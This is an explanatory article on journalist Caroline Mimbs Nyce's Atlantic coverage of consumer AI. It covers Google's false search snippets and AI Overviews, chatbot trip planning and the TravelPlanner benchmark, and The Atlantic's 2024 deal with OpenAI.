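# Caroline Mimbs Nyce's Writing on AI's Social and Cultural Effects

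## Nyce and The Atlantic's coverage of AI since 2022

Caroline Mimbs Nyce is a journalist who covered consumer artificial intelligence for The Atlantic, an American magazine. Her documented articles on AI run from November 2023 to August 2024. They cover products that ordinary readers could use on their phones: a search engine that gave false answers, chatbots that technology companies promoted as travel planners, and programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. The Atlantic published much more about AI in those years, often on larger themes such as propaganda, delusion and the loss of a shared reality. In May 2024, the magazine's management also signed a commercial agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

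### From audience work to reporting

Nyce's first job was writing copy for Jira, a project management program, at the software company Atlassian, according to the biography on the Online News Association's page *Caroline Nyce*. She then held an editorial fellowship at National Journal before joining The Atlantic, where an old, undated masthead lists her as an assistant editor. At the magazine she worked in audience engagement, which means getting articles in front of readers, and led training for the whole newsroom in headlines, basic analytics, social media and search engine optimization.

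She later became a senior associate editor, wrote the magazine's flagship newsletter and advised on digital projects. She was also on the team that built the magazine's iPhone app, which won a Shorty Award for best news app in 2021. The biography, written after that award, mentions neither AI nor a reporting beat, though it describes her as someone who "obsesses over the future of the media industry".

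By November 2023, Nyce was a reporter at The Atlantic, according to Mazur (2023), and *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* describes how her article on Google came about. Matt Mazur ran Emergent Mind, a website that taught people about AI, and Google had picked up a piece of ChatGPT's nonsense that the site had quoted. An editor at The Atlantic saw the result and asked Nyce to look into it, and she interviewed Mazur. By Mazur's account the idea was the editor's, so the article may not have grown out of Nyce's earlier work teaching a newsroom how to reach the top of Google, though someone who has taught that knows how a results page is put together.

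### ChatGPT and the terms of the subject

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other media from patterns learned in existing examples, called training data. A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in conversation. ChatGPT is the best known, and Microsoft Copilot is another. An image generator, such as Midjourney or DALL-E, makes a picture from a written description. The Conversation's *Generative AI is Most Useful for the Things We Care About the Least* says these tools are attractive because they produce text, images and video far faster than any one person can by hand.

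Modern chatbots are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Joshua Bennett, a professor at MIT, described the technology in an Atlantic essay on poetry, quoted by MIT News. "A large language model is a prediction machine," Bennett wrote, explaining that it produces the most likely sequence of words based on its training data. Bennett argues that a good poem does nearly the opposite because it depends on surprise.

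Prediction of this kind also explains the technology's best-known fault, hallucination, in which a language model produces a false statement as if it were fact. *LLMs might not be the future of search, at least not yet* explains that these models are designed to produce plausible statements and do not know things. Their false statements can therefore sound as confident as their true ones. Vanity Fair's *Writers Block* (2023) recalls an early public example, when Google's chatbot Bard botched a question during the company's own product demo.

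OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Specialists already knew the company's earlier language models, but according to *Inside and outside the Language Machines (2024)*, an essay for the Modern Language Association, ChatGPT entered public consciousness in a way that its predecessor GPT-3 had not. The essay describes how "countless essays" by technology journalists followed in The New York Times, The Atlantic and The New Yorker. Vanity Fair reports that Nick Cave responded to a ChatGPT song "in the style of Nick Cave" by saying, "This song sucks." In an article cited by UX Magazine, "ChatGPT Changed Everything. Now Its Follow-Up Is Here", The Atlantic covered what the next model, GPT-4, could and could not do.

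This was an unusual technology story for a general-interest magazine. A writer could base an article on typing in a question and reporting the response, a test that readers with no technical background could repeat. The technology also produced prose, which is what a magazine sells. The Atlantic had to cover a technology that might compete with its writers, use their work as training data, and send them readers or keep readers away.

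### The articles

Nyce's documented AI work begins in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Her first article, published on November 6, 2023, is about false answers in Google search, some of which came from chatbot-written text. beSpacific reproduces its opening, in which Nyce asks Google a simple geography question and gets an absurd answer. Her second, *The AI Industry Is Stuck on One Very Specific Way to Use a Chatbot*, published on February 15, 2024, is about the industry's fondness for demonstrating chatbots with trip planning. In her third, *Why does AI art look like that?*, published in August 2024 just after the social platform X launched an image generator, Nyce asks why competing programs produce such similar pictures.

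A fourth article is on a related subject, but its authorship is less certain. "AI Has a Hotness Problem", about the improbable good looks of people in AI images, had been published by November 14, 2023, when Schonauer (2023) recommended it to an audience of photographers in *What We're Reading*. Schonauer credits the magazine and names no writer. The article is therefore evidence of The Atlantic's coverage of AI images at the time, but not reliable evidence of Nyce's views.

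Nyce usually starts from something small and odd that a product has done, asks the company about it, and then asks people outside the company to explain it. For the article on AI art, she contacted X, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney. X replied with a form email, Microsoft sent some guides to writing prompts and referred technical questions to OpenAI, and the other four gave no comment. So she asked researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, and two executives at Adobe, and reported several competing explanations without settling on one. Articles like this are easy to check, but they support only limited conclusions. A wrong answer about geography shows that a search engine can fail, but it would take much more work to show how often it does, or whom it hurts.

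### Colleagues and contributors

Charlie Warzel, by contrast, starts with the state of public life. He is a staff writer who writes the newsletter Galaxy Brain, and Crosscut's profile *Charlie Warzel* describes his interest in online extremism and the most powerful technology platforms. He asks what happens to a society whose members no longer share a set of facts. In "I'm Running Out of Ways to Explain How Bad This Is" (October 2024), he wrote about the false stories, including AI-made pictures, that spread around Hurricanes Helene and Milton. He argued that many of the people who shared such things did not much care whether they were true, because the pictures supported a worldview they already held. His "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event" (August 2025) opens with the journalist Jim Acosta interviewing an AI replica of a teenager who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting. Warzel generalizes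 from scenes like this to the whole culture, which gives the essays their force but also means that no single test could prove him wrong, whereas Google could refute Nyce's first article by fixing the answer.

Matteo Wong had written about AI and propaganda not long after ChatGPT appeared. CITAP's *Alice Marwick on ChatGPT and disinformation* quotes his argument that treating technology as the driving force behind disinformation implies that technology is also the cure, and that "emphasizing AI could be a mistake". Marwick, a disinformation researcher, explains that someone who worries only that a faked video will accuse a politician of a terrible crime has skipped the question of why that accusation would find an audience. Her point challenges much AI journalism, but it applies less to Nyce's search article, in which Google's software copied a falsehood that nobody had written to deceive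 and no audience was longing to hear.

Wong's later reporting covers people who fell into delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and researchers' efforts to work out why. The cause is hard to establish because a chatbot might start a delusion, feed one that had already begun, or merely be what a person in trouble happened to be using. Lila Shroff has reported on a related commercial practice, which Shroff calls "chatbait," of ending a chatbot's answers with an offer or a question that invites the user to carry on. Of all the magazine's AI coverage, this is closest to Nyce's, because a reader can open the product and watch it happen. But Nyce writes about chatbots and search boxes that fail at the job their makers advertise, while Shroff's concern is that chatbots are good at something users may not have asked for.

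Damon Beres has shaped this coverage mostly as an editor. He oversaw the magazine's technology section and launched its newsletter Atlantic Intelligence, which began in 2023 as an eight-week series to help readers understand AI and continued after the series ended. A newsletter like this places an article about one product alongside others on copyright, schools or elections, so subscribers read reporting like Nyce's as part of a larger argument about the technology. Beres also wrote the most pointed article on the magazine's own dealings with OpenAI, discussed below.

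The magazine's warnings about large-scale danger from AI came chiefly from outside contributors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, published "Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?" there in March 2023. He argued that because language models produce fluent falsehoods at almost no cost, bad actors can use them to flood public debate with more lies than anyone could answer. This argument does not depend on superhuman intelligence. Nyce found the same defect in a search result eight months later, but Marcus adds intent and volume. It is open to doubt whether the defect leads to the flood of lies he describes. Marwick's objection applies here too, since cheap lies still have to reach people who want to believe them.

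Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, raised a different worry in his essay for the magazine about AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a booking site. In an extract on the Berkman Klein Center's page *We need to control AI agents now* (2024), he describes AI that acts in the world as well as talking to us, and compares this to "a crossing of the blood-brain barrier between digital and analog". In trip planning, which Nyce had written about five months earlier, a chatbot that drafts a bad itinerary wastes the user's time, but an agent that books it also spends someone's money.

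### The agreement with OpenAI

On May 29, 2024, The Atlantic announced what it called a strategic content and product partnership with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), the deal made the magazine's articles discoverable in ChatGPT and other OpenAI products, with attribution and a link to the full text. The Atlantic's product team got "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology and a say in how future products would present news. The magazine was also building an experimental site, Atlantic Labs, to try out tools from OpenAI and others.

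The announcement of The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI doesn't give a price or use the word "training". But Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the multi-year agreement let OpenAI license the magazine's archive to train its models. Vox Media, which owns The Verge among other titles, signed a separate deal of the same kind. Axios also noted that OpenAI stood to gain some protection against future copyright claims, as well as good text.

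Objections came quickly, some of them in The Atlantic itself. A few days before the announcement, the magazine had published an essay by Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, who argued that media companies were making a mistake by rushing into such deals. Beres's article, *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, followed on May 30, 2024. According to Best of AI's summary, it mainly raises concerns about OpenAI's questionable past conduct and the potential for misuse of the technology. The union that represents the magazine's staff objected above all that management had not told employees what the agreement contained or how it would affect their work.

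Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive, answered for the magazine. He hoped that the partnership would bring in readers without changing what the magazine published, according to Best of AI. In the announcement he predicted that searching with AI models would become one of the fundamental ways in which people find their way around the web. In July he told The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024) that AI was coming quickly and that "We want to be part of whatever transition happens." (His interviewer's parent company had signed its own deal with OpenAI on the same day as his.)

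Thompson's more interesting defense was that a deal like his made it "more likely that The Times wins their lawsuit". The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, explains the reasoning. American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, and courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work. If OpenAI pays one publisher for its archive, a market for training material exists, and a company that copies another archive without paying has deprived its owner of a sale. The agreement could therefore weaken OpenAI's defense against other copyright holders, though Axios noted that it could also help OpenAI against claims from its own partners. The argument does little to answer the union's complaint, however, because the price is secret. Other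 publishers may learn that there is a buyer, but they and the magazine's own writers still have to guess what the work is worth.

Nyce's articles on search and on trip planning both predate the agreement. The search article is hard to reconcile with Thompson's forecast, since she had reported six months earlier on what AI-written text was already doing to search results. Her article on AI art came out nearly three months after the signing. Four companies, including OpenAI, gave her no comment, so any privileged access the product team had evidently did not extend to a reporter's questions about DALL-E.

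## False answers in Google search, November 2023

Nyce's first article on AI, The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023), describes two ways generative AI put false statements at the top of Google's results. The featured snippet, an established feature, copied errors that a chatbot had written and people had posted online. The new Search Generative Experience (SGE) also generated its own errors. Nyce concluded that Google may be "the least reliable it's ever been for clear, accessible facts".

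A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a web page and shows above its search results as an answer. SGE put an AI-written answer in the same place. It was a trial that users had to sign up for, according to Google's *Bringing Search Labs and generative AI in Search to Sub-Saharan Africa*. By November 9, three days after Nyce's article, Google had extended the trial to more than 120 countries and territories, as Ndungu (2023) reported in *Google's AI-Powered Search Expands to Kenya & 120+ Countries*.

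### The Kenya error

The error started with ChatGPT, which wrote that none of Africa's 54 recognized countries begin with the letter K, and that Kenya comes closest because it starts with a "K" sound. Matt Mazur's site, Emergent Mind, published the passage as an example of ChatGPT's output. Google's crawler, which gathers web pages for the search engine, collected the page. Google's algorithm then presented the passage as the answer, in a featured snippet, to people who searched for an African country beginning with K.

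Others had reported this before Nyce, and her article credits them. Futurism's *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023), by Maggie Harrison, appeared in August, after a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot of the snippet. Harrison also asked SGE the question, and it paraphrased the same Emergent Mind page. In October the journalist Christopher Ingraham posted the snippet on X, where millions saw it, according to Boing Boing's *Google returning AI nonsense in search highlights*. Nyce first came across it there.

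By the time Nyce ran the search herself, Google had switched to copying the snippet from a discussion on Hacker News, a technology message board, where a user had quoted the Emergent Mind page. Mazur had already objected, in a post that Boing Boing quotes, that the solution "can't be hoping individual site owners take down pages". The change of source supports his point, since deleting his page would have left the Hacker News quotation in place. SGE also gave Nyce its own version of the answer, in which no African country begins with K but Kenya "starts with a 'K' sound".

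Google had made mistakes like this before chatbots were common. Nyce recalls a snippet from 2017, reported by The Outline, that wrongly identified Barack Obama as the king of America. ChatGPT added a new source of fluent but false text for Google's software to copy.

### Nyce's tests of SGE

Nyce asked SGE why the singer Joe Jonas and the actor Sophie Turner were divorcing. The answer began with the couple's official statement but then presented as fact an anonymous claim from Us Weekly that Turner had found Jonas too controlling. Turner had not said this publicly. Nyce, who was unmarried, also asked who her husband was. SGE named her uncle and linked to her grandfather's obituary, which contains no such claim. A Google representative called this a "false premise" search, one that assumes something untrue, and added that anyone hoping to date Nyce would click the link and check.

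When Nyce asked whether people should wear face masks, SGE gave no answer. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search quality, had told her that the company kept the tool away from certain subjects that attract misinformation.

These trials don't establish a failure rate, because Nyce picked the questions and doesn't report how many others SGE answered correctly. She concedes that few users were likely to come across the Kenya answer. Harrison's trials in Futurism are a little more informative because they include successes. SGE correctly listed the European countries beginning with G, though it also placed Kenya among the African countries beginning with B. Nyce claims that Google had never been less reliable, but her article has no measurements from earlier years for comparison.

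### Errors that Google left in place

The Kenya snippet was still live when Nyce published, and Google had deliberately left it up. Nayak explained that staff remove a snippet by hand if it violates a policy, for example by containing hate speech. If a snippet is false but harmless, they leave it up and try to improve the algorithm that chose it. He said nobody could check the results by hand because 15 percent of each day's searches are ones Google has never seen before. He also said that Google keeps about 99 percent of spam out of its results and would fight AI-written spam just as hard.

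This is reasonable, since correcting one answer doesn't fix the others. But if 15 percent of searches are new, most have been made before, and by November the Kenya search was notorious. The spam figure is Google's own, and it doesn't apply here. Emergent Mind was a teaching site and Hacker News is a real forum, so even a perfect spam filter would have let both through.

A more serious example appeared a week later. On November 13 and 14, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact searched Google for the health benefits of eating glass. Each search returned one of two snippets, as it reported in *Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits* (2023). One recommended glass for weight loss, and the other praised it as a source of silicon. Both came from Emergent Mind, and Mazur told Full Fact that an early version of ChatGPT had written the text when someone asked it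 to lie.

Both snippets were gone by November 15, after Full Fact contacted Google and Mazur. Mazur had deleted the page himself, so it isn't clear that Google did anything. The Kenya snippet was still there. This roughly fits Nayak's policy, because Google's rules forbid dangerous medical claims but tolerate a harmless mistake about the alphabet. But the same weakness in the software produced both kinds of error. Futurism had asked Google about the Kenya error in August, and in November Google could still take medical advice from the same website.

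### Retrieval-augmented generation and other remedies

Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies and computer science at Northwestern University, told Nyce that companies should publish figures on the quality of their answers about important topics. The experts she interviewed also suggested that companies let outside researchers test their tools, or pay for more human oversight and fact-checking. Nyce was doubtful about fact-checking because Google had just cut at least 40 jobs in its news division, which had worked with fact-checking organizations. She could not find out whose jobs were cut, however, and Google said its work on misinformation was unaffected.

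The technical proposal was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given documents found by a search and writes its answer from them. It works in four steps:

1. The system runs a search on the user's question.
2. It selects pages, or passages from them.
3. It adds this text to the question and passes both to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the pages.

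Nyce describes the method as a way for a chatbot to cross-check its answer against what others have published. This description is generous, because in the basic design the chatbot retrieves the pages first and bases its answer on them, and no step checks whether the pages are accurate.

Suppose someone asks for an African country beginning with K. The search looks for pages that resemble the question, and few will resemble it more closely than a page where somebody has asked ChatGPT the same thing. A plain list of African countries contains the right answer, Kenya, but may not contain the wording of the question. The model receives a passage stating that there is no such country and repeats the claim. It gets the answer wrong because it follows its source, and might well have got it right by relying on its training data instead. Google told Nyce that it already used similar techniques.

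SGE also gave false answers when it cited reliable pages. When Futurism asked it for North American countries beginning with M, the list included Greenland, El Salvador and the District of Columbia, although the links led to respectable sources such as the US Geological Survey. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both whether an answer is true and whether the cited page supports it, because the source for SGE's false answer about Kenya fully supported that answer.

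### AI Overviews and their accuracy

In May 2024 Google moved AI-written answers from the trial into ordinary search results, under the name AI Overviews. Futurism's *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice* notes that early answers told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The Guardian's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* later found an overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the opposite of the right advice. In 2023 Google had responded to Nyce by pointing out that SGE was still a test. That defense no longer applies, since users can scroll past an AI Overview but cannot turn it off, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026).

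These examples are more alarming than Nyce's, but they are still single cases. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi later ran 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test through Google. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Miami Herald's reprint of the newspaper's report, gives an accuracy of 85 percent in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three points of that accuracy on Google's own corrected version of the test. This addresses the objection about errors but not the one about how people search.

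The report also overstates the problem when it calculates, from Google's five trillion searches a year, that there are tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9 percent error rate would mean some 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an overview. Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that only 18 percent did, which would reduce the figure to about 9 million. Even that assumes that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA's deliberately difficult questions.

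Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. They found no support for 11 percent of the claims. Most of these were not mentioned on any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent of all claims. The true share of unsupported claims could be nearer 5 percent, because the researchers did not read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited.

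The results for health questions are much worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions came from a collection for which physicians had written out what a good answer should contain. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7 percent of the statements that the researchers could check. Where physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2 percent of overviews made at least one of those claims. The overviews did better on emergencies, where 94.9 percent directed people to medical care with suitable urgency.

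Xu and colleagues had found support for almost 95 percent of claims about health, so the two studies seem to conflict. Different questions probably explain much of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words and were often medically complicated, while Xu and colleagues used trending questions. The studies also checked claims with different software, and Agnoli and colleagues found theirs stricter than human readers. Neither figure is the error rate of Google search as a whole.

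Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions in the health study, whereas Nyce's question about face masks had returned no answer. Google still seems wary of some subjects, since Xu and colleagues saw an overview on only 7.5 percent of political searches. Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest. They suggest that the model may rely on its training more than on the pages it retrieves, or may write its answer first and look for citations afterward. If so, readers can learn little from the links about where an answer came from.

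Google search still gives false answers like the one about Kenya. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, according to the Miami Herald reprint, Google listed him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google replied that such examples mostly involve searches nobody would make, a description that also fits the Kenya search. But people often search for news stories, and 404 Media's *Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* describes an overview of one of the site's articles that linked to a blog apparently written by ChatGPT instead of the original.

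### Whether readers check the sources

Nyce's experts objected to how Google presented answers as much as to the errors. Chirag Shah, a professor of information and computer science at the University of Washington, criticized a format that amounts to "Here's the answer" and gives people no reason to look at the source, even if the snippet has lost its context. Diakopoulos admitted that he had started to read SGE's answers and had to remind himself not to trust them. Nayak disagreed. He said that snippets are "usually an invitation to learn more", that it is a "fallacy" that people want a single fact and then leave, and that Google does not want to keep them on its pages. He accepted that some people would read an SGE answer superficially but argued that others would look further.

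Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured this. Pew analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, which contained 68,879 unique Google searches, 12,593 of them with an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with a summary and 16 percent of pages without one.

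The 1 percent figure weakens Google's reply about the imaginary husband, which depended on people clicking the link to check. It is less decisive about Nayak's remarks on snippets, because Pew did not study snippets separately. Even without an AI summary, most visits ended with no click on a result. People who saw summaries had also often searched for different things, since longer searches and questions are more likely to produce one. In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They still found the differences but made no claim about the cause.

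Google's AI Overviews keep people from leaving for other sites, whether or not Google wants that. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tracked more than 1,000 people for two weeks using a browser extension that removed the overviews from Google's pages for a randomly chosen group. An overview cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5 percent, the researchers report in ProMarket. Clicks on advertisements did not change, and neither did users' satisfaction, according to PPC Land. The experiment covered only desktop users of Chrome, so the effect on phones may differ.

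Publishers depend on those clicks. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that AI Overviews reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia, by about 15 percent according to Xu and colleagues. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. AI Overviews can't account for all of Business Insider's loss, because the period starts two years before their launch.

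The Atlantic had an agreement with OpenAI, but The Ringer (2026) reported in August that no publisher could stay in Google's search results while keeping its articles out of Google's AI. Some were considering leaving both, and Neil Vogel, who runs the publisher People Inc., said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". Xu and colleagues warn that if publishers lose the income to produce good pages, the overviews will have to draw more on what users post. Their own data complicate this prediction, since overviews that cited more credible sites were not much more faithful to them. However, Google's false answer about Kenya came from a page that was itself wrong, so the problem there was the source's accuracy rather than Google's faithfulness to it.

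## Chatbots as trip planners, February 2024

In her February 2024 article "The AI Industry Is Stuck on One Very Specific Way to Use a Chatbot", Nyce describes an eight-part plan that Microsoft's Copilot made for a day in Los Angeles. She lived in the city and could judge the plan without looking anything up, unlike most people who ask a chatbot where to go. Sumability's *Chatbots Struggle to Live Up to Travel Planning Hype*, a machine-written summary of the article, describes the day as unrealistic. The plan would fail even if all eight places were real, because someone has to travel between them. Google's false answers had a simpler fault, which a reader could show with one fact.

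Other journalists had already run into similar trouble. In Axios' *AI isn't 100% ready for trip-planning just yet* (2023), published three months earlier, Booking.com's app produced a plausible 10-day route through Badlands National Park, Mount Rushmore and Yellowstone. But Roam Around, a site billed as "your personal AI travel guide", responded to the request with five days of sightseeing in New York City. The itinerary began with a slice at Joe's Pizza, without specifying which of the several places by that name.

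### Why companies demonstrated travel

Companies had a plausible reason to choose travel. The web holds a huge amount of writing about destinations, and in Sumability's account Nyce accepts that chatbots should therefore be good at it. In practice they struggled to turn that material into a logical plan for one person. Travel also works well in live demonstrations. Most people in the audience have planned a trip, and a list of beaches, museums and restaurants immediately looks finished. Its faults emerge only when somebody follows it, which the presenter doesn't have to do.

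The article treats this gap between the demonstration and the trip as a reminder that AI has limits. According to Sumability, Nyce saw better uses for the technology in less "sexy" work such as drug discovery and protein design. That is a reasonable judgment about AI in early 2024, but it offers little help to someone who has just opened Copilot and wonders what to type. A flawed itinerary is also fairly harmless if the traveler reads it before setting out, because they can still ask for changes, such as four stops instead of eight.

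### The TravelPlanner test

According to Sumability, the article also cites researchers who gave chatbots 1,000 test requests and found that none succeeded on more than 0.6 percent. Those figures match the results that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, published the same month. (Sumability lists Microsoft among the companies whose chatbots they tested, but the models came from OpenAI, Google and Mistral.)

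TravelPlanner is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Each request includes a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget. Harder requests add more travelers and up to three requirements, such as a private room, Italian food or no flights. A three-day trip covers one city and a seven-day trip covers three. The system being tested uses tools to search a fixed database of nearly four million entries for flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and lodging, then writes a plan for each day.

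Xie and colleagues checked each plan against two kinds of rules. Eight were commonsense rules that the request didn't mention, such as including lodging, respecting minimum stays and not repeating a restaurant. The others covered what the traveler asked for, including the budget. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes each, so every request was possible. The researchers then reset the budgets based on the cost of the students' plans, because a generous budget would have made the task easier.

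A plan passed only if it met every rule. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, passed on about six of the 1,000 requests (0.6 percent), and the other four models passed on none. This scoring is severe because a model that meets each of ten independent constraints 90 percent of the time would meet all ten only about 35 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo met 63.3 percent of the individual commonsense rules. If the eight rules were independent and equally hard, it would have met all of them in 2.6 percent of its plans, close to the actual 2.0 percent.

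The scoring also gives every mistake the same weight. A plan fails if it leaves the traveler with nowhere to sleep on the second night, but also if it repeats a restaurant, which the traveler might not mind. Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the poor results, though, since GPT-4-Turbo met only 10.5 percent of the travelers' stated requirements even when the researchers counted each one separately.

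Many of GPT-4-Turbo's failures began with the search. On seven-day trips, it recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches, while the students' plans needed four. It sometimes entered the wrong year, got no results and repeated the same search until the test stopped it. When it lacked a fact, it often left a gap or made something up. About a third of its plans used only places and services in the database.

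Xie and colleagues also tested the model with all the information it needed. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose to 4.4 percent, so the 0.6 percent figure applies only to models that had to find the information themselves. The remaining errors often involved rules that depend on the whole trip, such as the budget. Between 25 and 37 percent of plans stayed within budget, depending on the difficulty of the request. The model sometimes planned to save money and then picked an expensive option, or gave the outbound and return flights the same number.

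### Scores since 2024

Language models working alone have improved a great deal on TravelPlanner but still fail most of its requests. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 21.2 percent of the same 1,000 requests. In *AutoRefine*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a plain agent built on the newer GPT-5.6-terra passed 34.4 percent of the benchmark's smaller set of 180 validation requests.

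Training or experience with the task helps more. Zhu and colleagues trained an open model on 180 sample requests, giving it partial credit for each rule it met, and reached 56.9 percent. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports 52.65 percent for a much smaller model that split each trip into easier problems. AutoRefine doesn't change the model. It compares failed attempts with successful ones, writes rules and procedures that would have prevented the failures, and keeps them only if they don't break plans that already worked. This raised GPT-5.6-terra's score to 80.6 percent. In a longer experiment, AutoRefine reached 89 to 91 percent on requests it had not learned from.

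The highest scores come from language models joined to other software, and this was already true when the models themselves were weak. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, used a solver, a program that finds a combination satisfying every condition or proves that there isn't one. Their system works as follows:

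1. The language model breaks the request into steps that describe its conditions.
2. It translates the steps into computer code.
3. The solver searches for a plan that meets all the conditions at once.
4. If no such plan exists, the solver identifies the conditions that conflict, and the language model suggests a change, such as a larger budget or a different city.

In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) produced travel plans without a solver. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a batch of plans, a program listed the rules each one broke, and the model combined and revised the better ones. This process succeeded 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for a single attempt by Flash. The researchers then gave the remaining requests to the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved all of them.

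*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere between these approaches. Its agent states a condition, acts, and checks the result before moving on, but software has already removed the options that would break the budget or the traveler's requirements.

| System | Help beyond search tools | Plans that met every rule | Requests | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
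| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 0.6% | 1,000 test | Xie and colleagues |
| o3 | None | 11.3% | 1,000 test | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | None | 21.2% | 1,000 test | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-terra | None | 34.4% | 180 validation | Qiu and colleagues |
| Planner-R1 | Training on similar requests | 56.9% | 1,000 test | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-terra with AutoRefine | Rules and procedures from earlier attempts | 80.6% | 180 validation | Qiu and colleagues |
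| GPT-4o | Step-by-step checks and filtered options | 65.6% | 180 validation | Jeong and colleagues |
| Language model with solver | Formal solver | 93.9% | 1,000 test | Hao and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Checking program | 100% | 180 validation | Lee and colleagues |

A perfect score here means less than it seems to, because Lee and colleagues' checking program had the benchmark's rules, and nobody can write down in advance every rule for a family vacation. Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested this difficulty in *TREK* (July 2026). They built 800 harder requests around 13 kinds of traveler, such as people with children or a disability, and worked out which facilities each would need without saying so. A third of the requests had no solution, and the right answer to those was to refuse and explain why.

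The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2 percent of the solvable requests, and the median model did so for 6.6 percent. GPT-5.6 failed mostly on the travelers' unstated needs, which it met in 46.3 percent of the cases where they applied. It passed every other measure at least 86.7 percent of the time. A real traveler could avoid some of these failures by stating needs such as wheelchair access.

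One measure was whether the plan left enough time to travel between places, which is the difficulty with a crowded day in Los Angeles. GPT-5.6 failed it on 13.3 percent of requests and the weakest model on 93.8 percent. By this measure, the best models now usually avoid the mistake Nyce noticed, though a weak model may still produce a schedule that is impossible to follow.

Human raters judge plans less strictly than TREK's scoring program does. *DeepTravel* (2025) reports that human raters passed 82.58 percent of the plans its system made in a live service.

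### Agents that book and buy

The chatbots Nyce wrote about suggested a trip and left the user to arrange it. Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, can also pay for one. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user, using a separate virtual computer for each person. Muse searches for, books and changes flights through the travel technology company Duffel, according to Caribbean News Digital's *Meta lanza nuevo agente de IA*. It can also open an airline's own website, where the user can add a loyalty program.

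Agoda, a booking site, announced in October that Muse users in Singapore could reserve its hotels. easyJet has said that British customers can authorize Muse to book flights. However, Airways Magazine's *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval* notes that the announcements don't explain how checkout works.

OpenAI's Dots, which followed at the end of September, can also make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), a reporter for the South Korean site iNews24, asked Dots for transport and lodging for a weekend in the coastal city of Gangneung. It looked up trains, compared places to stay by price and location, and favored those Seo could reach by bus from the station. It then found the booking page. This was one successful trial of a short, simple trip, but Dots used current timetables and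 prices.

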